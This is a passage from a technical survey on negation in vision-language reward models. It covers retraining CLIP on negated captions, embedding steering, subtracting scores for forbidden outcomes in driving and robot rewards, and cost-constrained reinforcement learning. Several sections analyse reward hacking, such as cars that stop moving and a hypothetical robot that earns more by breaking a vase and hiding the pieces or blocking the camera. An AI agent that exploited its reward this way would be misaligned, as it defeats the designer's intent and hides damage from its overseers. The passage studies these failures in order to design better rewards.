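Alhamoud and colleagues built the largest set of matching captions. For about 10 million images, a language model suggested objects that would be plausible in the scene but were missing from the caption. An object detector checked that they really were absent, and the language model wrote captions that mentioned their absence. This gave some 30 million negated captions. Another 40 million came in groups of four, one true and three false, and for these the training penalised the model when it preferred a false caption. As a control, they also retrained CLIP on the original captions of the same images. The results for COCO, in percent, were:

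| Training captions | Recall@5, original queries | Recall@5, negated queries | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No retraining | 54.8 | 48.0 | 39.2 |
| Original captions | 58.8 | 54.5 | 34.7 |
| Negated captions | 58.5 | 57.8 | 47.3 |
| Negated captions and groups of four | 54.2 | 51.9 | 54.4 |

The abstract reports a 28% gain on multiple-choice questions, which matches NegCLIP's gain of 27.6 points, from 28.6% to 56.2%. The introduction gives 40%, but no gain in the results reaches 40 points. That figure may come from CLIP's gain of 15.2 points, which is 39% of its starting score.

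On multiple choice, the gain clearly comes from the negated captions, since training on the original captions made CLIP worse. The evidence is weaker for retrieval, which is closer to what a reward model does. CLIP gained 9.8 points on negated queries, but 6.5 of those came from the original captions. The model that did best on multiple choice found fewer of the right photographs than the control did.

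The retrieval gain could also come from a model that ignores the negated clause. If a query says that there is no fork, the matching photograph contains no fork, so a model that skipped that clause would find it as easily as with the original query. After training on negated captions, recall was almost the same for the two kinds of query (57.8% and 58.5%), as it would be if the model had merely stopped looking for the fork. In the notation of the previous section, the weight $\beta$ of the forbidden thing would then have gone from positive to about zero, but a prohibition needs it to be negative.

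This shortcut isn't possible in Park and colleagues' test, which pairs one sentence with two patches of the same photograph. Retraining only CLIP's text encoder on negated captions raised accuracy from 57.7% to 64.1% in the smallest of four versions, and from 57.3% to 63.0% in a larger one. Retraining on ordinary captions of the same images gave 60.5% and 60.0%, so the negations account for about half of the improvement. The test has only 440 items, and the advantage of negated captions over ordinary ones in the smallest model is just 16 items, but it appeared in all four versions, so it's unlikely to be chance. SigLIP, another contrastive model, reached 68.2% after the same retraining. These models still get about a third of the pairs wrong, where guessing would get half wrong.

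Cai, Thomason and Rostami (2025), in *TNG-CLIP*, generate negated captions during training instead of preparing a fixed set. For each image, they find the most similar image in the batch, choose a noun that appears only in that second image's caption, and insert it into a template such as "but not a boy around". They also pair each image with the negation of a whole caption from a different image. Changing the negations on each pass through the data worked slightly better than using a fixed set (51.6% against 49.5% on the COCO questions). Their best model answered 52.5% of those questions correctly. They measured unmodified CLIP at 16.3%, but the other baseline used for this test is 39.2%, which reduces their gain from 36 points to 13.

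The retrained model of Cai and colleagues still has difficulty with plain denials, where the true sentence only denies something. On COCO, it answers 44.8% of these questions correctly, about the same as the 43.3% for the mixed type, where the sentence affirms one object and denies another. On VOC2007 the types differ much more, with accuracy of 85.9% for affirmations, 72.8% for the mixed type and only 36.4% for plain denials. That last figure is well above the 8.3% they measured for CLIP, but not far above the 25% expected from guessing. A prompt for a robot may be closer to the mixed type, since "a hallway with no broken china" also describes what is there.

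Retraining can also make a model represent negation incorrectly. ConCLIP's training pushed images away from captions that negate a visible object. Alhamoud and colleagues found that the model gives negated captions nearly the same embedding, whichever object they negate. As a reward model, it could hardly distinguish "no vase" from "no lamp".

Xu (2026), in *Omni-NegCLIP*, explains such failures by distinguishing two kinds of denial. A caption that denies something present in the image should score low, and one that denies something absent should score high. Xu reports that models trained on one kind did worse than unmodified CLIP on the other. A reward model has to handle both kinds because the prompt stays the same while the frames change, so "no broken vase" is true until the vase breaks and false afterwards.

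Xu's training pushes images away from captions with false denials and pulls them towards captions with true ones. It adjusts only the early layers of the text encoder, which learned negation better than the later ones. The gains over CLIP were up to 52.7% for false denials and 12.5% for true ones. These are presumably relative gains, since Singh and colleagues had already measured CLIP at 66.4% on the test of false denials, and adding 52.7 points would take it above 100%. On the test of true denials, the one with two patches, a relative gain of 12.5% would raise CLIP's score to about 65%, roughly what Park and colleagues had already achieved.

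All these gains came without changing the basic form of the shared space, in which each image and each text is a single vector and the two are compared by cosine similarity. This is strong evidence against the view that the geometry prevents any sensitivity to "not". The modest results on tests that pair one sentence with several images don't show that the geometry is the remaining obstacle, because the training data are also far from ideal. Most of the captions negate only one object, and many were written by language models.

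### Steering without retraining

Sammani and colleagues looked for signs that CLIP already registers negation internally. They had a language model negate 4,000 captions, then trained a linear classifier to tell the originals from the negated versions by the internal state of CLIP's text encoder. At the fourth layer it was right at least 99% of the time in all three versions of CLIP they tried. The classifier's weights define a direction $W$, scaled to length 1. For a negated query, they shift the internal state $h$ of each layer a little way in that direction:

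$$h'=(1-a)\,h+a\,|h|\,W,\qquad a=0.13$$

They tested this on 900 short queries, such as "a supermarket scene with a shopping cart but no cashier", with 25,000 photographs to choose from. A generative model again judged whether the top photograph showed the scene without the excluded thing. It did for 44.9% of queries with unmodified CLIP, 54.3% with steering, and 53.1% with the CLIP that Alhamoud and colleagues had retrained. With a smaller model as the judge, the retrained CLIP scored higher than steering, at 55.9% against 53.7%, so the two methods are about equally good on this test.

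Steering changes neither the image embeddings nor the scoring rule, so its success is further evidence that the existing space can represent some negation. It also complicates the scarce-data explanation, because CLIP's original training was apparently enough for the text encoder to register that a sentence contains a "no", but not enough for the final embedding to reflect it properly. However, the 99% doesn't show that the encoder registers what the "no" applies to, since a classifier can reach that figure by detecting the negation word alone.

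The direction $W$ is also the same for every query. If the shift happened only at the last layer, it would push "no vase" and "no lamp" the same way and could not specify which object to avoid. Since it starts at the first layer, later layers can combine it with the noun, and the better search results suggest that they do so to some extent. Sammani and colleagues report that steering found a valid image for eight of their ten queries about unusual scenes, while two retrained models found one for five. This suggests that steering generalises better than retraining, but ten queries are too few to settle the matter.

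### From absent objects to events

Nearly all of this concerns objects, while the vase's owner wants to exclude an event. Alhamoud and colleagues retrained on captions that negate only objects. Cai and colleagues also negated whole captions, which can include actions, but their matching tests cover objects. Park and colleagues took 82,000 of their captions from questions about images that had the answer "no", so these captions also negate actions and properties, as in "not swimming". Training the smallest CLIP on these captions alone raised its accuracy on the test with two patches to 64.3%, compared with 63.2% for their 147,000 captions about absent objects. Training on negated actions therefore seems to help, at least with actions that a still image shows.

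Videos provide a little more evidence. NegBench's video questions cover both actions and objects, and retraining CLIP on captions that negated only objects raised its accuracy on these questions from 32.1% to 44.9%. Alhamoud and colleagues don't give separate results for actions, so the improvement could come mainly from questions about objects. Even "riding, not walking" can be judged from a single frame, because any frame of the clip shows people riding.

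The video tests could not have reliably detected a vase falling over. Alhamoud and colleagues embedded each clip by averaging the embeddings of four frames, and an average doesn't depend on the order of its terms. A clip of a vase falling over would get the same embedding as a clip of somebody standing it up again if the same four frames appeared in reverse. No set of captions can correct that, though a video encoder that takes account of order could. This structural limit comes from the averaging, not from negation, so it would affect the prompt "knocking over the vase" just as much.

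Penalising every frame with a toppled vase, the shortcut mentioned earlier, avoids the problem of order. The prohibition then concerns an object's state, which is closer to "not swimming". But the encoder must bind "on its side" to the vase and not to an umbrella on the floor. Sammani and colleagues leave queries with several interacting objects and actions to future work, and the household robot's prompt is such a query.

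### Experiments that would separate the explanations

A fairly simple experiment could show which part of the model fails on a given prohibition. Researchers would collect hallway frames with the vase upright and with the vase on its side, varying the robot, the lighting and the other objects, and embed them with an unmodified image encoder. Without using any text, they would then search for the vector that best separates the two groups by cosine similarity, and test it on new frames with a different vase. If that vector works but the prompt doesn't, the image embeddings contain the necessary information and the text encoder fails to map the prompt to a suitable vector. Retraining the text encoder would then have a clear target. If no vector works, no wording of the prompt can help unless the image encoder changes.

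A negative result would not prove that single vectors are the problem, because a better image encoder might separate the frames. To test the geometry, one could train two models on the same images and captions, one using single vectors and cosine similarity and the other using a dense map. One could then increase the number of well-matched negated captions in steps and test both models on objects and events absent from training. Both should keep improving as captions are added if data are the main problem, whereas the single-vector model should level off while the other keeps improving if geometry is.

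Kang and colleagues made one such comparison for spatial relations. With the same synthetic training images, the dense maps reached 62.6% on the four-choice test, while CLIP retrained with its usual single vectors stayed at 25.5%, about chance. They tested only one amount of data, but the gap is large enough to suggest that single vectors make "left of" and "above" hard to learn. For "not", the retraining results suggest that the problem lies in the training data. "Without knocking over the vase" may involve both difficulties, since a model must represent the negation and also connect the vase to the fall.

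## Describing the forbidden outcome and subtracting its score

A designer can avoid using "not" in a prompt by writing a negative goal, which describes the forbidden outcome affirmatively, for example "a vase knocked over". The program subtracts the score for this description from the reward, so the text encoder doesn't need to learn what "not" means. This suits contrastive models, since they handle affirmative sentences far better than denials. It works only if the model recognises the outcome itself and not just the objects involved.

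### Two scores and one vector

Let $w_+$ be the embedding of the positive goal, $w_-$ that of the negative goal and $v$ that of the camera frame, all of length 1. With positive weights $a$ and $b$, the reward is

$$R=a\,(v\cdot w_+)-b\,(v\cdot w_-)=v\cdot u=|u|\cos(v,u),\qquad u=a\,w_+-b\,w_-$$

The combined reward therefore equals a single score against the vector $u$, multiplied by the length of $u$. That length is the same for every frame, and multiplying all rewards by the same positive number doesn't change which policy is best. Subtraction thus leads to the same best policy as an ordinary vision-language reward whose prompt has the embedding $u/|u|$. This holds even if the text encoder would never produce that embedding from a sentence.

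In the red zone example, the robot took the detour only if the prompt gave the zone a negative weight more than twice the size of the door's weight. With two goals, the designer can set $b$ to three times $a$ if the encoders respond equally strongly to the door and the zone.

Kim and colleagues offer a reason why training seldom produces such a vector by itself. Training pulls the caption "a cat without a dog" towards its matching pictures, none of which shows a dog. Suppose that a picture's embedding is a sum of the things it shows, each in a positive amount. The caption's weight on "dog" then has no direct effect on how well it matches these pictures. But the caption's embedding has a fixed length, so any weight on "dog", positive or negative, leaves less for "cat", and the best weight on "dog" is zero.

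The proof covers only how training pulls captions towards matching pictures. Contrastive training also pushes captions away from the other pictures in the batch, and a picture with both a cat and a dog would push the weight on "dog" below zero. Kim and colleagues expect that push to attach mainly to the word "without", which all such captions share, and hardly at all to the particular noun. They conclude that no score based on a single vector can reject a concept. This is too strong, because $u$ in the algebra above is a single vector with a negative weight on the forbidden thing, but their argument explains why the text encoder would be unlikely to produce such a vector.

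Their own method handles the exclusion outside the text encoder. A parser finds the excluded noun, and the program removes that noun's direction from the query's embedding. It then subtracts a penalty if the picture matches the noun too well. On their image collections described earlier, this raised mean average precision for one version of CLIP from 63.2 to 82.8 without retraining. Removing the noun's direction without the penalty gave 73.2. The CLIP models that Park and colleagues and Alhamoud and colleagues had retrained reached 72.9 and 68.8, so for objects, subtracting a score works better than the retraining tried so far.

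Some pictures have a high similarity to almost any noun, so Kim and colleagues' penalty compares a picture's similarity to the excluded noun with its similarity to the things the query affirms. This reduces false alarms but doesn't eliminate them. The driving rewards described below subtract the raw similarity without this comparison.

Other work on image search also treats the excluded part separately. *Not Just What's There* (2026) identifies the negated concept and then suppresses the image's match with it, without fine-tuning CLIP. *SpaceVLM* (2025) represents a negated caption as a subspace, on the grounds that no single point can represent all the pictures that lack a cat. As explained earlier, a reward with one fixed prompt doesn't need such a point.

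### A collision as the negative goal

Ye and colleagues built LORD around a negative goal alone. They argue that "drive safely" is hard to compare with a picture because there are endless ways to drive safely, whereas a collision is easy to imagine. At each step the car receives

$$R=1-\cos(v,w_-)$$

where $w_-$ stands for "a collision is happening". For images and videos they adapted the sentence to "White car collides with a blue car", because their simulator shows the learning car in white and the others in blue.

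The simulator, Highway-env, shows highway traffic from above. It normally draws cars as coloured rectangles, but Ye and colleagues used realistic car pictures instead to help CLIP recognise them. The policy chooses lane and speed changes based on the positions, speeds and orientations of nearby vehicles, not the pictures. Besides single images, Ye and colleagues tried video clips with a video model and written descriptions of the traffic with a text model.

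They trained every policy on four lanes and tested it in three traffic settings, with 17 runs in each. A run succeeded if the car survived 30 time steps without a collision. In the densest traffic, on five lanes, the number of successful runs was:

| Reward | Image | Video | Text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative goal, subtracted | 11 of 17 (64.71%) | 14 of 17 (82.35%) | 10 of 17 (58.82%) |
| Positive goal, "drives safely" | 5 of 17 (29.41%) | 10 of 17 (58.82%) | 4 of 17 (23.53%) |

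For images alone, the gap of six runs is weaker evidence than the percentages suggest, because two equally good policies would differ by at least that much about 8% of the time. The difference is in the same direction in all three versions, however, and luck in the test runs would rarely produce the combined result of 35 successes in 51 runs against 19. The runs vary the traffic but apparently not the training, so an unusually good or bad training run could still explain some of the difference.

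Ye and colleagues also trained a car without any language in the reward, giving it a constant 0.2 per step, and it succeeded in 9 of 17 runs (52.94%). A constant reward can teach a car to avoid crashes because the car stops collecting it after a crash. LORD's reward gives the same incentive, since one minus the similarity is positive in practically every frame. The image version of LORD succeeded in two more runs than the constant reward, a difference well within chance, and even the video version's lead of five runs could be luck.

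The positive goal did worse than the constant with images and text. Much of the gap between the positive and negative goals may therefore be due to how badly "drives safely" worked rather than how well the collision prompt did. Ye and colleagues think the car learned from the positive goal to accelerate and neglect collisions.

The experiment also does not isolate the effect of moving the "not" out of the sentence, because it compares a concrete prompt with a vague one and neither contains a "not". A direct test would add a third car rewarded for similarity to "no collision is happening".

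The text version is even less informative about vision-language rewards, because the text model compares one sentence about a collision with another. A program calculates the time to collision from positions and speeds, then writes phrases such as "A collision will be happening in 3s" into the traffic descriptions.

### A car that stays where it is

The cars in Ye and colleagues' experiment could not stop to avoid collisions, because their speed settings ran from 20 to 40. In *VLM-RL*, Huang, Sheng and colleagues (2024) tried the same reward in CARLA, a more realistic simulator where the car has continuous control over steering, acceleration and braking, and can stop. In tests, the car averaged 0.17 km/h and reached none of its destinations.

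A car can score fairly well on this reward by standing still, because a parked car seldom looks like part of a collision. It can keep earning reward this way because the experimenters ended an episode only after the car had spent 90 seconds below 1 km/h. When they added a reward for speed, the car averaged 18.9 km/h and succeeded on 67% of the test routes. But by the end of training, 92% of its episodes included a collision, and in tests its average speed at impact was the highest of any method compared.

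A car that simply lost one point for each collision also stayed almost motionless, at 0.37 km/h, so a penalty doesn't have to come from a language model to have this effect. Penalties don't fully explain the problem, though. Huang, Sheng and colleagues also tested Rocamonde and colleagues' method with "a car is driving safely" as the goal, and that car averaged 0.20 km/h. No car learned to drive in CARLA from a reward that relied on CLIP alone, whether the reward added a score or subtracted one.

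### Adding a positive goal

VLM-RL gives the car both something to seek and something to avoid:

$$R=0.5\cos(v,w_+)-0.5\cos(v,w_-)$$

The paper's example of a positive goal is "the road is clear with no car accidents", and its negative goal is "two cars have collided with each other on the road". The program doesn't use $R$ directly as the reward. It limits $R$ to the range from −0.03 to 0 and stretches this range to run from 0 to 1. The result $r'$ sets a target speed, and the car scores points for driving close to it:

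$$r_{\text{speed}}=1-\frac{|\text{speed}-r'\,v_{\max}|}{v_{\max}}$$

where $v_{\max}$ is the maximum speed. The program multiplies this by three further terms, each between 0 and 1, for staying in the middle of the lane, pointing along the road and not swerving.

This explains why the car moves. On a clear road $r'$ should be near 1, so a parked car gets almost no reward. In a scene that resembles a collision, the target speed falls to zero and stopping gets the most reward. The incentive to drive comes from the handwritten speed formula, and the two sentences only adjust it. The adjustment is also sensitive, because a change of only 0.03 in similarity moves the target speed across its whole range. If irrelevant details of a scene change $R$ by 0.01, the target speed changes by a third of the maximum.

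Huang, Sheng and colleagues trained versions with both goals or only one, keeping the handwritten terms in each. In tests on ten routes they found:

| Goals | Success rate | Average route completion | Speed at collision (km/h) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.02 |
| Negative only | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| Positive only | 0.75 | 0.89 | 1.47 |

All three versions drove at about 19 km/h, so the safer version was not safer because it drove more slowly. Using both goals clearly helped, while the difference between the two single goals is too small to matter. The figures are averages over three training runs, and the experimenters tested the best saved policy from each run. Part of the gain might come from scaling. A single similarity has a different range from the difference between two similarities, so the limits of −0.03 and 0 would not suit the single goals, and each would presumably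 need its own tuning.

*DriveMind* (Wasif, Moore and colleagues, 2025) uses the same subtraction, with "the car is about to crash" and "no collisions occur" as its standard prompts. A second model writes new prompts when the scene changes a lot. The full system succeeded on 97% of routes. Without the handwritten terms for speed, lane position, heading and stability, the car drove at 0.58 km/h and never succeeded. Without the subtracted pair of scores, it still drove at 17.6 km/h and succeeded on 67% of routes, but hit things harder. In this system, the car learned to drive from the handwritten terms, and the language scores made it safer. *DriveMind* doesn't independently confirm LORD's failure in CARLA, because its figures for LORD exactly repeat those in *VLM-RL*.

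### A "no" in the positive goal

Both teams put a negation back into the positive goal, with "no car accidents" and "no collisions occur". If the text encoder passes over the "no", the positive goal rewards the accident that the negative goal penalises. Suppose that an embedding has one feature for a clear road and one for an accident, and that the encoder weights them equally in "the road is clear with no car accidents". The combined vector is then

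$$u=0.5\cdot\frac{(1,1)}{\sqrt2}-0.5\cdot(0,1)\approx(0.35,\,-0.15)$$

With "the road is clear" alone, it would be $(0.5,-0.5)$. When the "no" phrase is added, the accident still counts against the car, but its weight relative to the clear road falls by more than half. In this example, deleting the "no" phrase would make the prohibition stronger.

The version with only a positive goal may be an exception to the earlier statement that nobody appears to have trained an agent on a negated prompt. If Huang, Sheng and colleagues used their example sentence, this car learned from a prompt containing a "no". We can't tell from its 75% success rate how CLIP understood the "no", because the same sentence also says that the road is clear, and the handwritten terms also shaped the driving. Comparing it with a car trained on "the road is clear with car accidents" would test whether the "no" made a difference.

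One recorded failure is consistent with affirmation bias. When another vehicle hit the car from the side, the similarity to the positive goal dropped little, even though the goal's description was now false. The similarity to the negative goal rose sharply, so the difference between the two still fell as intended. The positive score may also have changed little because most of the road still looked clear.

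Huang, Sheng and colleagues present a theorem that their reward leads to the desired driving and away from the undesired kind. The proof assumes that the embeddings accurately capture the meaning of both images and sentences. Given this assumption, the conclusion follows almost directly from the formula, since frames score higher when they look more like the positive goal and less like the negative one. The evidence on negation casts doubt on the assumption, at least for the positive goal.

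They also argue that two goals make the reward more robust. They prove that changing the frame's embedding by some distance changes the reward by at most that distance, but their lemma gives the same limit for a single prompt. The combined vector gives a tighter limit, the distance times $|u|$. If the two goals have a cosine similarity of 0.8, $|u|$ is about 0.32, so disturbances affect the raw score less. But the difference between a safe frame and a collision shrinks by the same factor, and stretching the score afterwards enlarges both again.

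### Does the score detect collisions or cars?

A negative goal for driving, such as "two cars have collided", mentions cars as well as a collision. In one recorded drive by Huang, Sheng and colleagues, the car approached a stationary vehicle, stopped behind it and continued when it left. No collision occurred, but the similarity to the negative goal rose during the approach and fell after the other vehicle had gone. They interpret this as a sign that the score reflects risk, but a score that reflected only the presence of nearby cars would change in the same way.

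The peak during the side collision is somewhat better evidence that CLIP recognises the crash itself, although the cars were also closest together at that moment. Ye and colleagues plotted their rewards and found lower values for collisions and when the car was close behind a slower vehicle, which also fits both explanations.

The distinction may not matter much for driving, because a car that keeps its distance from other cars will avoid most collisions, even if CLIP can't tell a collision from a traffic jam. But the vase's owner doesn't want the robot to treat a standing vase as a bad outcome, even one less bad than a broken vase.

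In the third failure that Huang, Sheng and colleagues recorded, the car left the road. Its similarity to the positive goal fell, as it should, but its similarity to the negative goal fell too, presumably because a scene off the road looks less like two cars colliding on it. Because the formula subtracts the negative score, the second fall offset the first and the difference stayed nearly flat. Their goals mainly described collisions and did not mention leaving the road.

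### A penalty for seeing the vase

Returning to the hallway, suppose that embeddings have three features, for the door, for a vase and for something lying on its side. The negative goal is "a vase knocked over". A text encoder that pays more attention to the object than to what has happened to it might give the sentence the embedding $(0,\,0.9,\,0.44)$. The robot is at the door, and its reward is the similarity to "the door", $(1,0,0)$, minus the similarity to the negative goal:

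| What the frame shows | Embedding | Penalty | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Door, no vase in view | $(1,0,0)$ | 0 | 1.00 |
| Door and standing vase | $(1,1,0)/\sqrt2$ | 0.64 | 0.07 |
| Door and fallen vase | $(1,1,1)/\sqrt3$ | 0.77 | −0.20 |

The fallen vase now scores lower than the standing one, so subtraction has corrected the earlier result, in which the prompt with "without" gave the fallen vase the highest reward of all. But most of the penalty is for the vase being visible. Keeping a visible vase upright reduces the penalty by about 0.14 per frame (0.774 − 0.636), whereas getting a standing vase out of the picture reduces it by 0.64.

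This can make breaking the vase worthwhile. If the robot stays at the door for 100 frames with the standing vase in view, it earns about 7. If it knocks the vase over, spends ten frames pushing the pieces behind a cupboard and keeps them out of view for the remaining 90, it earns 10 × (−0.20) + 90 × 1.00 = 88. It earns even more, without breaking anything, if it blocks the camera's view of the vase but not of the door. A robot that carries the camera can turn away from the vase instead.

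The example exaggerates the effect because the vase takes up much of the simple picture. In a crowded frame, the penalty for the vase being visible would still be about twice the penalty for its being on its side, since the two are roughly in the ratio of their weights, 0.9 to 0.44. If the robot can't hide the vase from the camera, the 0.9 part becomes a nearly constant deduction and only the 0.44 part influences what the robot does. Subtraction is therefore much safer with a fixed camera that has a clear view.

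Parsing the prompt automatically could make this worse. Kim and colleagues' parser extracts the main noun of the negated phrase, which works for "no traffic light". But it would presumably extract "vase" from "without knocking over the vase", and the penalty would then apply to the vase whether or not it was upright.

### Contrasting "fallen" with "standing"

Subtracting two similar sentences from each other cancels what they share. The designer can use this by basing the penalty on the difference between "a vase knocked over" and "a vase standing upright". If the second sentence has the embedding $(0,1,0)$, the new penalty vector is

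$$(0,\,0.9,\,0.44)-(0,\,1,\,0)=(0,\,-0.1,\,0.44)$$

The penalty is now 0 with no vase in view, −0.07 with a standing vase and 0.20 with a fallen one. The robot gains 0.27 per frame by keeping the vase upright, and hiding a standing vase no longer reduces the penalty. In a crowded picture, where the door is one of 20 equally strong features, the total reward is 0.24 with a standing vase, 0.22 with none and 0.14 with a fallen one, which is the order the owner would want.

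A related approach compares the sentences by probability. The survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes MineCLIP, a reward model for Minecraft that calculates the probability $P$ that a video matches the goal rather than one of several other sentences. The reward is $\max(P-1/N,\,0)$, where $1/N$ is a baseline that filters out uncertain matches. A designer could turn this into a penalty with "fallen" as the goal and "standing" as the only alternative, which makes $N=2$. With the same invented embeddings and a scaling constant of 0.1, the probability of "fallen" is 0.50 with no vase in view, 0.33 with a standing vase and 0.88 with a fallen one. The penalties are 0, 0 and 0.38, so the robot neither gains nor loses by looking at an intact vase.

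The contrast works only if the encoders distinguish the two states of the vase. If the embeddings of the two states are nearly identical, the difference between them is small and may depend on incidental wording, and giving it a larger weight also magnifies the errors. The experiment proposed earlier, with frames of upright and fallen vases, would show whether the image embeddings contain the distinction.

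Cancelling the vase also removes the part of the sentence that specified which object must not fall. If an image shows an umbrella lying beside the door and no vase, with equally strong features for the door, the umbrella and something lying on its side, its penalty is 0.44/√3 ≈ 0.25. The fallen vase gets only 0.20. Under the original negative goal, the penalty would also have been 0.25 for the umbrella, but 0.77 for the fallen vase. The contrast therefore penalizes something closer to "anything lying on its side" than "a vase knocked over". A real encoder might represent a fallen vase as more than the sum of a vase and a fallen thing, but the binding tests described earlier suggest that CLIP often doesn't.

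A picture can replace one of the two sentences. Zhang, Alchaer and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Zero*, score a robot's progress as

$$\Phi(s)=0.7\cos(v_s,w_+)-0.3\cos(v_s,v_0)$$

where $v_0$ is the embedding of the first frame. Subtracting the starting picture rewards the robot for changing the scene. On recordings of five simulated tasks, such as opening a drawer or stacking cubes, the resulting reward was positive for 13 of 18 steps towards completion and for all six jumps from start to finish. The method worked best when the change was large and visible. In the peg task, the peg was only about seven pixels long in CLIP's input, which is less than the width of one of the patches into which the model divides the image. The comparison includes no version without the subtracted picture, so it doesn't show how much the subtraction contributed.

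Subtracting the score for the starting picture would reward knocking the vase over, because the vase is intact in that picture and a fallen vase makes the scene look less like it. Subtracting the score for a photograph of this particular vase on its side would be more useful. That photograph would also show the hallway, the lighting and the robot, so the designer would again need to cancel what the two states share, by adding the score for a matching photograph with the vase upright. This avoids the text encoder, but the designer has to stage each forbidden outcome beforehand.

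None of these contrasts removes the incentive to hide a vase that has already fallen. In the example with two sentences, pushing it out of view still raises the reward by 0.20 per frame. The designer could add cameras, or have the program record a fall and continue the penalty until a camera shows the vase upright again. With that record, the reward would also depend on earlier frames, so it could no longer be computed by comparing the current frame with one combined vector.

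### Choosing the weight

Subtraction lets the designer decide how much a violation counts, but it doesn't determine the right weight. In the red zone example, the weight had to exceed a minimum before the detour earned the higher reward. There can also be a maximum, because a heavy penalty favors standing still when every route carries some risk.

In the hallway, a frame at the door scores 0.10 more than one elsewhere, so a robot that spends 80 frames there gains 8. Suppose that even a careful robot knocks over the vase in one run out of ten, and the fallen vase raises the similarity to the negative goal by 0.05 for the remaining 90 frames. If the positive goal has a weight of 1 and the negative goal a weight of $b$, the expected loss is 0.1 × 0.05 × 90 × $b$ = 0.45$b$. When $b$ is above about 18, this loss exceeds the gain, and the robot does best by never leaving its starting position.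 The designer can't calculate this limit in advance without knowing how often a trained robot will knock over the vase.

Longer lists of prohibitions make the choice harder. Ye and colleagues suggest adding further negative goals, such as running a red light or occupying an emergency lane. If the program subtracts all their scores, the list still reduces to one combined vector:

$$u=a\,w_+-b_1w_1-b_2w_2-\dots-b_nw_n$$

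Faint similarities to several forbidden outcomes can then lower the reward as much as one clear violation, and a strong match with the positive goal can offset either. Tetteh and Fleming therefore keep the score of the negative prompts separate from the reward and use it as a penalty whose weight changes during training.

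## Treating a prohibition as a limit on cost instead of a term in the reward

When a program subtracts a score from the reward, the designer has to decide how many points a violation is worth. A constrained decision process asks instead how many violations are acceptable. Every step has a cost as well as a reward, and the program adds up the two separately. Training then looks for the policy $\pi$ that solves

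$$\max_{\pi}\;J_R(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_C(\pi)\le d$$

where $J_R$ is the expected total reward of a run, $J_C$ is its expected total cost, and $d$ is the budget. For the red zone, the cost could be 1 for each step on the paint and 0 for every other step. $J_C$ is then the average number of red steps per run.

### A penalty that adjusts itself

A common way to solve this problem uses a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$, which is a penalty per unit of cost that changes during training. The policy learns to maximise $J_R-\lambda J_C$. After each batch of runs, the program compares the average cost with the budget and updates the penalty:

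$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\big(0,\;\lambda+\eta\,(J_C-d)\big)$$

The constant $\eta$ sets the size of the adjustment. The penalty rises while the agent is over budget and falls while it is under.

Suppose that the robot loses one point of reward per step, and that a shortcut saves 6 steps but includes 3 steps in the red zone. With a fixed penalty $p$ per red step, the shortcut gains 6 points and loses $3p$, so the penalty deters the robot only if $p$ is greater than 2. If a moved cupboard makes the detour longer, so that the same shortcut saves 15 steps, $p$ has to be greater than 5. A penalty of 2.1 would therefore keep the robot out of the red zone in the first layout but not in the second.

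A limit of zero red steps rules out the shortcut in both layouts. With $\eta=0.1$ and three red steps per run, $\lambda$ rises by 0.3 per batch. It reaches 2.1 after seven batches, and the robot switches to the detour. After the cupboard moves, the robot crosses the paint for another ten batches until $\lambda$ reaches 5.1. The designer doesn't have to retune the penalty, but $\lambda$ rises only when the robot breaks the rule. This is acceptable when the robot is only crossing red paint, but a robot learning to avoid a vase would break many vases first, so this kind of training should be done in a simulator.

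*SafeDojo* (2026), a training method for vision-language-action models, uses a multiplier because a fixed weight can still favour high-reward runs that exceed the cost limit. Yang and colleagues warn that very large penalties can destabilise training or produce an agent that does not move.

A budget of zero can have the same effect, since $J_C$ is never negative and $\lambda$ can then only rise. In an earlier example, even a careful robot knocked over the vase in one run out of ten. With a budget of zero, the penalty would keep growing until the robot stayed at its starting position, whereas a budget of 0.1 falls per run would let it go to the door carefully. An owner can also judge a limit of one fall in ten runs, but can hardly judge a weight of 18 on a similarity score.

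Several prohibitions can each have their own cost, budget and multiplier, so that staying well under one limit doesn't make up for exceeding another.

### CLIP's danger score in the multiplier

An agent usually incurs a collision cost only when it collides. In *Seeing Before Colliding*, Tetteh and Fleming (June 2026) tried to add an earlier warning from CLIP. Their main test used a simulated racing car on a walled track with barriers. Each run lasted 1,000 steps, with a cost of 1 for every step in contact with an obstacle and a cost budget of 25.

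CLIP compared the camera image with four descriptions of good driving and four of bad driving, such as "the racecar is about to crash into the barrier". The program averaged the cosine similarities within each group, giving $u^+$ and $u^-$, and rescaled them to lie between 0 and 1:

$$r=\frac{u^++1}{2},\qquad c=\frac{u^-+1}{2}$$

Unlike in VLM-RL, the two scores followed separate paths. The program multiplied $r$ by 0.1 and by a confidence factor, meant to mute frames on which CLIP is undecided, and added the result to the reward. The danger score $c$ went into the multiplier update as its average $\bar c$ over a whole round of training:

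$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\big(0,\;\lambda+\eta_1(J_C-d)+\eta_2(\bar c-\tau)\big)$$

with $\eta_1=0.035$, $\eta_2=0.01$ and a threshold $\tau$ of 0.5.

In the June results, the car averaged a return of 31.8 and a cost of 22.5 over five training runs, four of which stayed within the budget. A car trained with an ordinary multiplier and no CLIP had a return of 0.7 and a cost of 55.8. Tetteh and Fleming call a test episode with a cost above 100 a catastrophe. In MetaDrive, a traffic simulator, the share of these episodes fell from 41% to 26% at medium difficulty.

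Even if these results had held up, they wouldn't show that a sentence can set a limit. Only $J_C$ counts collisions in the update, using the contacts that the simulator reports, so the limit would remain if the designer deleted the CLIP term. Similarly, the owner of the hallway robot would need a sensor that reports red paint, and with that sensor the robot could obey the rule without a prompt.

The danger score threshold of 0.5 is also too low. It corresponds to a cosine similarity of zero, and CLIP normally gives a picture and a roughly relevant sentence a positive similarity. The average danger score was 0.624 on the racing track and about 0.60 in the hardest MetaDrive setting, and the individual racing frames shown in the June paper score between 0.619 and 0.636. All of these are above 0.5, so the CLIP term raises the penalty in every round, however the car drives. One appendix gives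 a median of 0.48 for safe stretches, but that would require a slightly negative average similarity and doesn't fit the other figures.

The CLIP term also has little effect on $\lambda$. It adds 0.01 × 0.124 = 0.00124 per round, while an excess of 15 contact steps adds 0.035 × 15 = 0.53. When the two terms balance, the CLIP term has lowered the budget from 25 steps to about 24.96.

### What remained of the results

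In September, Tetteh and Fleming reported a similar result from their own records. The update in their program gives CLIP even less weight than the June formula does, and they calculate that the CLIP term tightens the budget by 0.0012 contact steps. They recomputed the multiplier without that term for 189 training runs, and it changed by at most 0.00036.

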